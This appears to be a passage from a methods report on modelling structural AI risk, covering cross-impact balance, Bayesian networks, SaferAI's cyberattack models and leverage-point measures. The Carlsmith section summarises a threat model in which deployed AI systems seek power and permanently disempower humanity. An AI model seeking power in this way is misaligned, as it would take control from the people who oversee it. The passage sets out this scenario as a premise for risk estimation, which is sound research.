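| Fierce race | | +3 | 0 |
| Mild race | | −1 | 0 |
| Short tests | +1 | | +1 |
| Long tests | −1 | | −1 |
| Weak law | +1 | +2 | |
| Strong law | −3 | −2 | |

A combination is *consistent* if the scores favour every state in it. With a fierce race, short tests and a weak law, the three columns add up to +2, +5 and +1, so nothing pushes any of the states to change. Of the other seven combinations, only a mild race with long tests and a strong law is consistent.

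A *succession rule* determines what happens to an inconsistent combination. Suppose a government passes a strong law while the race is fierce and tests are short. The scores now favour a mild race (by 2 to −2) and a weak law (by 1 to −1). If only the most inconsistent state changes at each step, the race becomes mild first, tests get longer, and the law stays strong. If all inconsistent states change at once, the law becomes weak in the same step as the race becomes mild, and the race then becomes fierce again. The judgements are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come from the assumption about timing.

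The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied the method to the whole world. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) divides civilisation into 11 systems, such as the economy, energy and world order, with 45 possible states in total. AI is part of information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged. The institute's team made 1,832 judgements, on a scale from −3 to +3, about how these states would affect each other in 2040. Of the 4.05 million possible combinations, 11 are consistent. The succession rule leads every other combination to one of these *attractors*.

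About 41 percent of combinations lead to a world of illiberal democracies, rival blocs and low growth, and 17 percent lead to "Mad Max", the institute's name for a world of failed states and economic collapse. Only 1.3 percent lead to the "Hope Attractor", which has strong democracies, little violence and a managed rollout of information technology, though the climate still warms by 2.5 to 4°C. In Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026), an August update with 10 attractors, the present world deteriorates unless people intervene.

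Homer-Dixon argues for cross-impact balance on the grounds that system dynamics usually requires measured quantities, which political knowledge rarely provides, so global models tend to represent physical processes well and social ones poorly. Cross-impact balance can use an expert's rough judgement, and anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and run the model again.

However, the percentages count every combination equally, including some that hardly anyone would expect, so they are not probabilities. They also depend on how finely the team divided the states. The scores measure the team's confidence that an effect exists, not its size, so a small effect the team is sure of can outweigh a large one it doubts.

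The number of combinations that lead to the Hope Attractor has also varied between versions. It was 11,118 in Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues' *Polycrisis Core Model* (2025), which changed all inconsistent states at once. It rose to 51,733 in version 3.0, which changes one state at a time and rules out impossible jumps, and to about 67,000 in the August update. Revised judgements may explain part of the increase. According to *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of one of Homer-Dixon's webinars, he said that succession rules "make a difference to outcomes" and that succession is only "an analogue of time".

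The calculation shows only that the team's judgements about a good world support each other, though Homer-Dixon writes that the Hope Attractor is "real". Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in the scores to be mostly unbiased and so cancel out. But if a small team is too optimistic about what democracies can do, that optimism will skew many scores in the same direction.

### Checking whether a pattern is an artefact

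In all these cases, the emergent pattern may come from the modeller's choice of equations rather than from the causes on the map. One way to check is to keep the causal claims, change the modelling choices that lack a good justification, and see whether the pattern remains.

Ray did this more thoroughly than most. In the original equations, legitimacy has no direct effect on how many proposals the agency can process, so it is unsurprising that one can recover without the other. Ray tried four versions with direct links, such as one in which a backlog damages legitimacy and another in which low legitimacy restricts the use of AI. Legitimacy and processing capacity could still recover separately in all four. But legitimacy, which collapsed in the baseline, recovered in two of them.

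Another of Ray's results disappeared when chance was modelled differently. With one common way of adding chance, about one run in six produced a "zombie" agency that kept processing proposals after the public had lost all faith in it. When Ray instead simulated each person's decision to copy someone else, no zombie agency appeared in 100 runs. In 38 of those runs, legitimacy recovered but the backlog didn't clear, and in the other 62 neither happened.

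The equivalent check for a model built on judgements is to have someone else make them. The Cascade Institute explained its model to Anthropic's Claude and asked Claude for its own scores. Homer-Dixon reports that 40 percent matched the team's exactly and 86 percent were within one point. Claude's scores produced six attractors instead of 10, and one was nearly identical to the Hope Attractor. This suggests that the good outcome does not depend on the team's exact scores, although the number of attractors does. The evidence is weaker than a second panel of experts would provide, because Claude learned the method from the team and was probably trained on much of the same research.

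A pattern that passes these checks follows from the causal assumptions, but those may be wrong, so it must eventually be tested against data. If legitimacy has two stable states, surveys should find that most science agencies under similar political pressure are either widely trusted or widely distrusted. If most fall in between, the two states probably come from Ray's assumption that people copy each other until nearly everyone does the same thing.

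## Bayesian belief networks: adding probabilities and losing loops

A simulation shows what follows from a given set of inputs, but it cannot show how likely the outcome is unless someone attaches probabilities to those inputs. A Bayesian belief network attaches a probability to everything on the map, but the modeller has to give up feedback loops or unroll them over time, which takes considerable extra work.

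The network consists of a *directed acyclic graph*, which is a diagram of arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point, and a *conditional probability table* for each factor. The table gives the probability of each of the factor's states for every combination of states of its direct causes, called its *parents*. If a factor has no parents, its table gives one probability for each state.

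Together, the tables determine the *joint distribution*, which is the probability of every possible combination of states. To find the probability of one combination, one looks up each factor's entry and multiplies them:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation assumes that causes further upstream give no extra information about a factor once the states of its parents are known. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a substantive claim, and it also reduces the number of probabilities needed. Twenty yes-or-no factors have 1,048,576 combinations of states, but if no factor has more than three parents, 160 probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every combination.

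### A worked example: race pressure, testing and incidents

In this invented network, race pressure (R) makes weak testing (W) more likely, and both make a serious incident (I) within the year more likely. Race pressure also has a direct arrow to incidents because hurried companies may monitor their products less carefully after release. Each factor is either true or false, so someone has to decide, for example, how few weeks of testing count as weak.

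The probability of high race pressure is 0.6. Testing is weak with probability 0.7 under high pressure and 0.2 under low pressure. The table shows the joint probability of each combination of pressure and testing, along with the probability of an incident in each case.

| Race pressure | Testing | Probability of this case | Probability of an incident in this case | Case and incident together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
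| High | Weak | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.168 |
| High | Good | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Low | Weak | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Low | Good | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.0064 |

The last column adds up to P(I) = 0.208, so there is about one chance in five of an incident.

The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes. If an incident has happened, the probability that race pressure was high rises from 0.6 to 0.89, which is the share of the last column's total that comes from the first two rows (0.186 ÷ 0.208). This doesn't mean that race pressure caused the incident, since some incidents would have happened anyway.

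### Seeing good testing and enforcing it

The probability that a company tests well is 0.5, and the probability that it tests well and has an incident is 0.0244. Once an observer learns that a company tests well, the probability of an incident is therefore 0.0244 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.049.

If a government required good testing at every company, the probability of an incident would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, which is higher than the 0.049 for companies that test well voluntarily. Only 36 percent of those companies face high race pressure. A legal requirement would change the testing but leave 60 percent of all companies under high pressure, and those companies would still cut corners in other ways.

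Pearl writes the probability of I when good testing is observed as P(I | good testing), and its probability when a policy enforces good testing as P(I | *do*(good testing)). To calculate the second, one deletes every arrow into the factor that the policy controls, sets that factor to its new state and leaves the other factors' probability tables unchanged. This deletion is needed because enforced good testing, unlike observed good testing, is not evidence about race pressure.

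Removing race pressure lowers the probability of an incident to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.056, which is lower than enforcing good testing achieves. Observing that race pressure is absent would give the same probability as removing it, because the network contains no cause of race pressure that could also affect incidents.

These results depend on the direction of the arrows, which the probabilities alone cannot determine. Two experts could therefore agree on how often each combination of events occurs and still disagree about what a testing law would do. Suppose the arrow between the first two factors ran the other way, with weak testing raising race pressure because early releases provoke rivals. If testing is weak half the time, and race pressure is high with probability 0.84 after weak testing and 0.36 after good testing, every entry in the last column of the table stays the same. But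 enforcing good testing would now also reduce race pressure, and the probability of an incident would fall to 0.049.

### The cost of the tables

A yes-or-no factor with n yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Two causes need four, as in the example, and ten need 1,024. An expert who spent a minute on each would need 17 hours for that one factor, and would have to estimate probabilities for many combinations that nobody has ever seen.

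A common shortcut is *noisy-OR*. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and that the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails to produce it:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Here p₀ is the chance that the effect happens without any listed cause, and the product includes only the causes that are present. An effect with ten causes now requires 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

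The drawback of noisy-OR is that it assumes causes do not strengthen each other. In the example, an incident has a probability of 0.02 with neither cause, 0.1 with race pressure only and 0.2 with weak testing only. Noisy-OR then gives 0.27 for both together, compared with 0.4 in the original table, and the overall probability of an incident drops from 0.21 to 0.15. The model can no longer represent weak testing being especially dangerous at a company that is also in a hurry, and interactions of this kind are a large part of what people mean by structural risk.

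Data can correct some of the experts' numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for judging when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small dataset, and using a larger dataset for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert estimates a 70 percent chance of weak testing under high pressure, with a confidence worth ten observed releases, the estimate counts as seven cases of weak testing in ten releases. If researchers then find weak testing in 12 of 30 real releases, the updated figure is 19 out of 40, or 47.5 percent. This works only for observable factors, and for AI the most important probability tables often describe events that have not happened.

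### Unrolling a loop over time

A loop would make the factorisation circular. If race pressure causes weak testing and weak testing causes race pressure, each factor's probability table requires the other's result first. The usual solution is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which has a copy of each factor for every time step. Arrows can run forward in time but never back, so the diagram has no loops, even though a factor can still affect its own later state through other factors.

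To restore the rival's reaction in the race example, one can add an arrow from this year's testing to next year's race pressure. Let high pressure have a probability of 0.8 after a year of weak testing and 0.4 after a year of good testing. If nobody intervenes, race pressure stays at 0.6 and the probability of an incident at 0.208, year after year. The interventions, however, change places:

| Policy | Incident probability, year 1 | Each later year |
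|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Enforce good testing every year | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| Remove race pressure every year | 0.056 | 0.056 |

In the first year, removing race pressure is the better policy, as it was in the network without feedback. From the second year on, enforcing good testing is slightly better because it has also reduced race pressure. The network without feedback therefore ranks the two policies wrongly for every year after the first, even though all its probabilities are correct.

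Adding time steps increases the number of probabilities the network needs. The original network needs seven. If each factor also depends on its own state a year earlier, every later year needs 16, so ten years need 151. Modellers usually avoid this by using the same tables for every later year, but then they assume that the race works the same way throughout, which is hard to defend for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The time step also has to be short enough to capture the quickest reaction. If a rival responds within three months, the network needs quarterly steps, and the arrow for a regulator that responds after three years then has to span 12 steps.

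### Carlsmith's argument and the networks built on it

The best-known probabilistic argument about AI risk is close to a Bayesian network. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
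|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
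| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

A Bayesian network of six yes-or-no premises, with an arrow from each premise to all the later ones, would need 63 probabilities. Carlsmith gives only the six for the path on which every premise is true. Catastrophe could also happen by another path, for instance if someone builds such systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other paths.

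Carlsmith also warns that people find it hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In the race example, high pressure has a probability of 0.6 and weak testing 0.5. Someone who forgot that the two are connected would multiply these to get 0.3 for both, but the correct figure is 0.42. The same difficulty arises when new evidence comes in. Someone who is now certain of Carlsmith's first premise could replace its 65 percent with 100 and get 7.9 percent overall. But if these systems arrived sooner than expected, people have had less time to make them safe, so the probability of the third premise should probably change too.

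Carlsmith's chain of premises leaves out the feedback that his prose describes. He expects early failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and thinks such corrections might be enough to avert catastrophe. The calculation includes these corrections only within the probabilities for the fourth and fifth premises. A reader can dispute the 40 percent but cannot see how much of it depends on how quickly governments would react.

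The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to put a wider set of arguments into one model. It extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, and added software that could take probability estimates. The model covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities might then grow, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, and how safety research might help. One of its estimates of catastrophe came from Carlsmith's argument.

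Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, set out to replace most of this labour with a language model. Meyer estimates that a single MTAIR model takes 200 to 400 expert-hours (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). The new system, AMTAIR, first extracts the factors and arrows from a text, then generates questions about the probabilities. From Carlsmith's paper it produced 23 factors, 29 arrows and more than 100 such questions. Since Carlsmith gives explicit estimates for only a handful of claims, the language model had to infer most of the answers.

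Some of the numbers in Meyer's account are inconsistent. In *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, an excerpt from the Carlsmith network gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208. That is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, but disempowerment depends on the first five, which gives 0.054. The excerpt also lists the risk of catastrophe as 5 percent, although its 95 percent chance of catastrophe after disempowerment, and none without it, implies about 20 percent. The background chapter attributes a different set of six probabilities to Carlsmith, and these multiply to about 6 percent, not the stated 5. A program could catch such errors by multiplying out the tables, but Meyer leaves automatic detection of inconsistencies to a future version.

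Meyer's test on a second paper is more relevant to structural risk. *Bucknall Case Study* concerns an article by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI could raise existential risk indirectly, through arms races between states, concentrated corporate power, stable repressive regimes and worse political decisions. Two people independently turned the article into a network by hand. They agreed almost completely on the main factors and arrows but differed by as much as 30 percentage points on the probabilities. In the race example, a change of that size, lowering the chance of weak testing under pressure from 70 to 40 percent, would reduce the probability of an incident from 21 to 15 percent. Two readers are too few to establish how well people agree in general, and Meyer describes a full validation as future work.

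Agreement on the arrows may also reflect the format. AMTAIR's instructions require the language model to capture feedback loops "though they must be represented as DAGs" (directed acyclic graphs), and then to check that no cycles remain. An arms race is a cycle, so anyone converting one into this format has to drop an arrow or unroll the loop over time, and a reader of the finished network cannot tell that the source described a loop.

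AMTAIR's policy example has the same problem. Meyer estimates that mandatory safety certification might cut the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from about 5 to about 1.2 percent. The calculation changes one table and holds the others fixed. If certification drove developers to another country, or eased the race as enforced testing does in the time-sliced example, other tables would change too.

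Meyer accepts that automated extraction makes errors, but argues in the thesis's *Discussion* that even a partly accurate model improves on conflicting, unwritten mental models. This is a good defence of the diagram, since the two readers compared their arrows and found that they matched, but a weaker defence of the 1.2 percent figure.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to measure and manage AI risk, begins with specific attacks and asks how much AI adds to each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

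1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a hacking benchmark.
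5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each estimate.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, which gives a distribution of total damage.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups, the attempts per group, the success rate and the damage per success by 20 percent each, the annual damage would roughly double, to $20.7 million. An evaluation of hacking skill alone would miss most of that increase.

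*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that SaferAI has built nine such models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It compares current AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975, the year of the first large probabilistic study of reactors. Besides estimating the total risk, SaferAI uses *Shapley values* to work out how much of it comes from each factor. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the factors could be introduced.

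In the race example, race pressure adds 0.08 to the probability of an incident if it is counted first and 0.2 if it is counted after weak testing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.14. The value for weak testing is 0.24, which makes testing look far more important, but the calculation treats the two as separate inputs even though race pressure also causes weak testing. Switching race pressure from always high to always low would cut the probability of an incident by 25 percentage points, the same as switching testing from always weak to always good. A modeller who divides up the risk this way can undervalue a cause that does its harm through other causes.

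Dependence between stages is another difficulty. If an attack has two stages and an AI system has a 50 percent chance of being good enough for each, its chance of being good enough for both is 25 percent if the two abilities are unrelated and 50 percent if they always occur together. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion paper from SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies, and recommend Bayesian networks as one way to represent them.

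### Thresholds, and a workshop on which model to use

Jackson and colleagues propose a network that starts from a decision about an AI system and works back to the evidence. Many companies have published thresholds beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards, but the definitions often depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold down into measurable factors. Their example is phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. One factor, the increase in phishing caused by AI, has four possible states and might depend on how easily criminals can get suitable tools and how well filters detect the messages. The final factor could have states from "low" to "intolerable", and a company or regulator would act when the probability of "intolerable" became too high.

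People would still have to choose the limit, and the difference between seeing and doing affects whether a policy appears to meet it. If the limit in the race example were 6 percent, a regulator who looked only at companies that already test well would expect a testing law to meet it, with a risk of 4.9 percent. But the risk in the law's first year would be 6.8 percent.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 22 experts, compares this approach with SaferAI's. SaferAI's scenarios show how an attack proceeds and where it could be stopped, and their output is in dollars. The network shows how attackers, defences and AI capabilities jointly determine whether a threat has crossed a threshold. An emerging consensus among the experts was that the field needs several models, because asking whether a risk has crossed a threshold is different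 from asking which safeguard would reduce it most.

The question is somewhat urgent because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define these methods, and the workshop report finds no consensus on what they are. Participants doubted that more detailed models would help while data are so scarce. They also regarded many current estimates as lower bounds, since any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong.

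The workshop report suggests that agreement between models on which intervention works best can matter more than agreement on the amount of damage. This is sensible if the models' errors differ. But the report notes that most current risk models are static, and static models can all be wrong in the same way. In the race example, any number of them could rank removing race pressure above enforcing good testing, and all would be wrong from the second year on.

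### What would have to change for structural risk

None of these models was designed mainly for structural risk. Carlsmith, MTAIR and the main example in AMTAIR deal with loss of control, while SaferAI's published models and the phishing example deal with misuse. The workshop report covers only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out labour displacement and algorithmic bias. Murray and colleagues want their method to work for the four systemic risks they take from the Code of Practice: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

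One reason is that their calculation needs events that can be counted. An attack has a beginning, a success rate and a financial cost, but a gradual loss of trust in the news can't be measured in attempts per year. Reducing it to a yes-or-no factor such as "trust has collapsed" would hide most of the decline that people want to prevent.

Networks are better suited to showing how a structural condition makes many separate accidents or attacks more likely at once. If five developers each had weak testing half the time and their decisions were unrelated, all five would have weak testing in the same year about 3 percent of the time. If they shared the same race pressure, the figure would be 10 percent, using the probabilities from the example. An analyst who modelled each developer separately could get every individual risk right and still underestimate the chance of an industry-wide failure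 by a factor of three. Adding race pressure as a common parent in existing misuse models would be a modest change, and it would let those models represent one part of structural risk.

Feedback is harder to represent in a Bayesian network. According to the workshop report, adding time steps is feasible but would greatly increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty. The report also mentions rebuilding static models frequently or simulating the individual actors instead. Another possibility is to use a Bayesian network for the probabilities of the uncertain inputs and a stock-and-flow model to calculate how the loops affect the outcome. For example, if growth rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 were equally likely in the capacity-limiter model and the limiter's response were 0.6, capacity would have a one-in-three chance of growing without a ceiling.

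## Leverage points: what they are and how to test a claimed one

Most people who draw a causal map want to know where to intervene. They call a promising place a *leverage point*, but they use the term in three senses:

- a kind of change that ranks high on a well-known list by the systems scientist Donella Meadows;
- a factor with many connections in a diagram;
- a factor whose change moves a stated outcome the most per unit of effort.

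A place in a system can be a leverage point in one sense and not in the others. *A systems thinking approach to understanding youth active recreation* selected factors by counting arrows and shortest paths, then sorted them into four levels based partly on Meadows's list. Neither step shows how much more active young people would be if one of the factors changed.

For a policymaker, the effect of a change is what matters. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines causal influence as the change in collective outcomes for a fixed level of intervention. Dividing by effort gives

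leverage = (outcome with the intervention − outcome without it) ÷ effort

Using this formula requires specifying the outcome, the date at which to measure it, and the unit of effort. In the first year of the Bayesian race example, enforcing good testing lowers the probability of an incident by 14.0 percentage points, and removing race pressure lowers it by 15.2. Suppose enforcement costs $10 million and removing the pressure costs $50 million. Enforcement then lowers the probability by 1.4 points per million dollars, compared with about 0.3 for removing the pressure, so enforcement has much more leverage despite its slightly smaller effect.

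### Meadows's places to intervene

Meadows trained under Forrester and wrote the first version of her list of leverage points on a flip chart at a meeting about world trade. Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system* (1997) reprints the magazine article that followed, which had nine entries. She later expanded the list to twelve. The table orders leverage points from weakest to strongest, with examples from AI.

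| Place to intervene | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| Numbers, such as taxes and standards | The fine for releasing an undertested model |
| Buffers | A reserve of trained testers for months when several models arrive at once |
| Physical stocks and flows | The location of chip factories and data centres |
| Delays | The time between an incident and a new rule |
| Strength of balancing loops | How much regulators tighten the rules after each incident |
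| Gain of reinforcing loops | How much each advance in AI speeds up the next |
| Information flows | Whether outsiders see the results of safety tests |
| Rules | Who pays when a model causes harm |
| Power to change the system's structure | Whether a regulator can create a new kind of licence without new legislation |
| Goals | Whether a company aims to release first or to release safely |
| The beliefs behind the goals | The belief that countries are in an AI race at all |
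| The ability to step outside any set of beliefs | Treating "race" as one description among several |

Meadows based the ranking on her experience and that of her colleagues, who had spent decades analysing companies, cities and economies. She did not derive it by trying each kind of intervention and comparing the results. She called the order tentative and said that every entry had exceptions.

The capacity-limiter model gives mixed support for Meadows's list. Adding an outflow from the limiter mattered more than most changes to the numbers, as the list predicts. But raising the limiter's response rate, b, from 0.5 to 0.6 created a ceiling where there had been none, even though b is only a number. Meadows allowed for this, noting that a number becomes powerful when it enters a range that sets off something higher on the list.

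That exception makes the ranking hard to refute. Since b is also the strength of a balancing loop, it fits two entries, and anyone who finds that such a number is powerful can reclassify it under the higher one. The list also ranks leverage points by power without accounting for the effort needed to change them. Meadows thought that systems resist change more strongly near the top of the list, so a government might achieve more with a fine it can impose this year than with a campaign against the idea of a race. The list works better as a prompt. A panel that has proposed only fines and standards could check the other entries for options it has missed.

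### Central in the diagram, therefore powerful?

Goals and beliefs rarely appear as factors in a causal loop diagram, so people looking for leverage points in one often use *centrality* instead, which scores each factor by its position. *Degree* is the number of arrows to and from a factor. *Betweenness* is how often the factor lies on the shortest path between two others. *Closeness* is higher when the paths between a factor and the rest are shorter on average. *Eigenvector centrality* gives more weight to connections with factors that are themselves central. Most of these measures came from the study of social networks, where each point is a person.

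The scores are attractive because they need no data or equations, and software always produces a ranking. But an analyst who dislikes one ranking can easily get another by using a different measure. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) reports that hundreds of measures now exist and that researchers add more than forty a year but have systematically validated only a few.

To get from "this factor is central" to "changing this factor would have a large effect", one has to accept several further claims.

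A causal effect spreads along every arrow at once, not just along the shortest path, and may come back around a loop. A long chain can also transmit more of a change than a short one. Three arrows that each pass on 90 percent of a change deliver 73 percent of it, while a single weak arrow might deliver 20 percent.

Betweenness and closeness scores ignore whether an arrow is positive or negative. For example, publishing a model's weights may help both outside safety researchers and criminals. Both arrows raise the factor's score, although the two effects could cancel out. The scores also can't show which way to push a factor. In an article reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly, Meadows repeats a story Forrester liked to tell about companies where people knew where the leverage point was but were pushing it in the wrong direction.

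Comparing factors only by their position on a map ignores differences in their scope. On a map of AI risk, "world supply of advanced chips" and "morale of one testing team" might have the same number of arrows. Some factors may also overlap, as "trust in government" and "trust in the AI regulator" do, so nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

Scoring factors one at a time assumes that they work separately, so it would miss cases where one depends on another. For example, protecting whistleblowers may achieve little unless a regulator has the power to act on what they reveal.

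Using these formulas to find leverage points assumes that a factor affecting many others also affects the one that matters. The formulas don't include an outcome, so the ranking is the same whether someone wants fewer incidents or faster progress.

### An extra step on one arrow

Centrality also depends on how finely the mapmaker describes each causal link. In the race diagram, incidents lead to regulation. The mapmaker could instead write that incidents cause public alarm, which leads to regulation. Similarly, the mapmaker could write that a rival's capability improves its products, and that better products raise race pressure. Neither added step changes anything in the world or the sign of any loop.

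The table shows the betweenness of each factor, following the direction of the arrows. If two shortest paths tie, each counts as half.

| Factor | Original diagram | With "public alarm" added | With "quality of rival's products" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Race pressure | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Incidents | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Regulation | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Rival's capability | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
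| The added factor | | 7 | 4.5 |

Testing still ranks first. Race pressure and regulation start with equal scores, but one addition puts regulation well ahead and the other puts race pressure well ahead. Someone who used these scores to choose between an antitrust exemption that lets developers coordinate and a bigger budget for the regulator would be basing the decision on a choice of wording.

Health researchers found the same instability when they calculated betweenness and closeness for five diagrams of how social norms and body weight affect each other. Four of the diagrams described the same system as the baseline, but one named the intermediate steps, one named both steps and parameters, one was simplified, and one left out redundant factors. Six factors appeared in all five diagrams, and their ranking changed from one diagram to the next. In the baseline, for example, the group's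 norm had a higher betweenness than individual body weight, which would favour community campaigns. When the researchers named the intermediate steps, body weight had the higher betweenness, which would favour helping individuals change their diets.

The exception was closeness measured along the arrows, which ranked the same shared factor first in four of the five diagrams. The researchers thought this might be a coincidence. They concluded that picking leverage points with either measure leads to false inference. They had found 29 papers that used network measures for this purpose, 22 of them from 2021 to 2023. The five diagrams show that ordinary drafting choices are enough to change the rankings, but because they all depict one system, they cannot show how often this happens in general.

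A correctly calculated closeness score can still mislead if it uses paths in the wrong direction. NetworkX, a popular software package, by default uses the paths leading into a factor, not those leading out of it. In the race diagram, the shortest paths from regulation to the other factors average 1.5 steps, which ties regulation with testing for first place as a source of influence. The shortest paths from the other factors to regulation average 2.5 steps, so the default setting ranks it last.

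### Centrality compared with known causes

The true causal effects in most real systems are unknown, so Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, simulated systems whose causal effects they knew. They generated random causal diagrams without loops, using four common shapes, 10 to 50 factors, and anywhere from few links to very many. They produced 5,000 observations from each diagram and used them to estimate a network of statistical associations, which has no arrows. They then compared each factor's scores on five centrality measures in the network with its causal effect in the original diagram, and repeated this 500 times for each setting.

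The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean centrality was a perfect guide. In larger networks with many links, the correlation fell and became negative for most measures. In most settings, choosing the most central factor was no better than choosing one at random for finding the factor with the largest effect.

Dablander and Hinne attribute the negative correlations to the loss of the causal arrows. If two factors cause a third, the statistical network usually also contains a line between the two causes. Factors near the end of the causal chains tend to have many causes, so they gain many of these extra lines and look central, although they affect little or nothing.

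Eigenvector centrality did much better, and its advantage grew as the networks became denser. But this result depends on the strengths of the links, which averaged 0.3 in the main simulations, with about a quarter negative. When the average was zero, so that half were negative, the steep improvement disappeared. Dablander and Hinne consider the first setting more realistic for data, but the race diagram is closer to the second, with four of its seven arrows negative.

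The study applies most clearly when analysts ignore the arrowheads, as some do with causal loop diagrams. It does not apply directly to an expert's diagram with the arrows kept. *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data* (2025) illustrates the danger of ignoring them with two networks that have identical centrality scores but different causal directions, so the best target in one could be useless in the other.

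### The case for screening large diagrams

A diagram with hundreds of factors is too large to understand by eye, and simulating it could take months. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* (2026) therefore argues for using graph scores to make a shortlist. The proposed method combines eigenvector centrality, calculated from incoming arrows, with scores for how much each factor influences others and depends on them. Analysts keep the smallest group of factors that accounts for most of the total eigenvector score, then check which feedback loops those factors belong to. The paper does not claim that a diagram alone can establish a leverage point, and leaves that to later simulation.

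Some evidence supports this approach. In *Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, Schoenenberger, Schmid and colleagues (2021) look for candidate levers using *control centrality*, a measure of how far one could steer a whole network by acting on a single factor. They cite an earlier case study in which changing factors with high control centrality had larger effects on key outcomes than changing factors with low scores. When they tried their full method on two established simulation models, it was more useful on World2, Forrester's model of the world economy and environment, than on a simpler model of phosphorus in soil and sediment. This difference is encouraging for screening, because people can analyse small models without it.

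Schoenenberger and colleagues also deal with the missing signs. After selecting a factor, they trace every path from it to the outcome, multiply the signs along each path and add up rough values for the delays. In the race diagram, regulation affects incidents by two paths. It lengthens tests directly, and it relieves the race pressure that shortens them, so both paths reduce incidents. If the law binds only the home company, regulation raises race pressure, and the second path increases incidents. The method would reveal this side effect, but it would not show which path is stronger.

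Screening can still discard a good candidate before anyone simulates it. A factor with no incoming arrows gets an eigenvector score of zero in the 2026 proposal, even though outside influences such as export controls are often the ones governments can change. The influence scores may bring some of these factors back. Simulating a few low-scoring factors along with the shortlist would be a simple check. If any of the low-scoring factors has a large effect, the screen is missing leverage points.

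### Simulating a diagram without data

*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* offers a middle way between scoring a diagram and building a full simulation from data. It converts a causal loop diagram into many simple stock-and-flow models, all with the same arrows and signs but with different guesses about the strengths:

1. The user labels each factor as a stock, a constant, or a flow or auxiliary variable, and chooses an outcome.
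2. The software writes a linear equation for each factor, in which every arrow has an unknown strength.
3. It draws each strength at random, between zero and a chosen maximum for a plus arrow and between zero and minus that maximum for a minus arrow.
4. It simulates each intervention and records how much the outcome changes.
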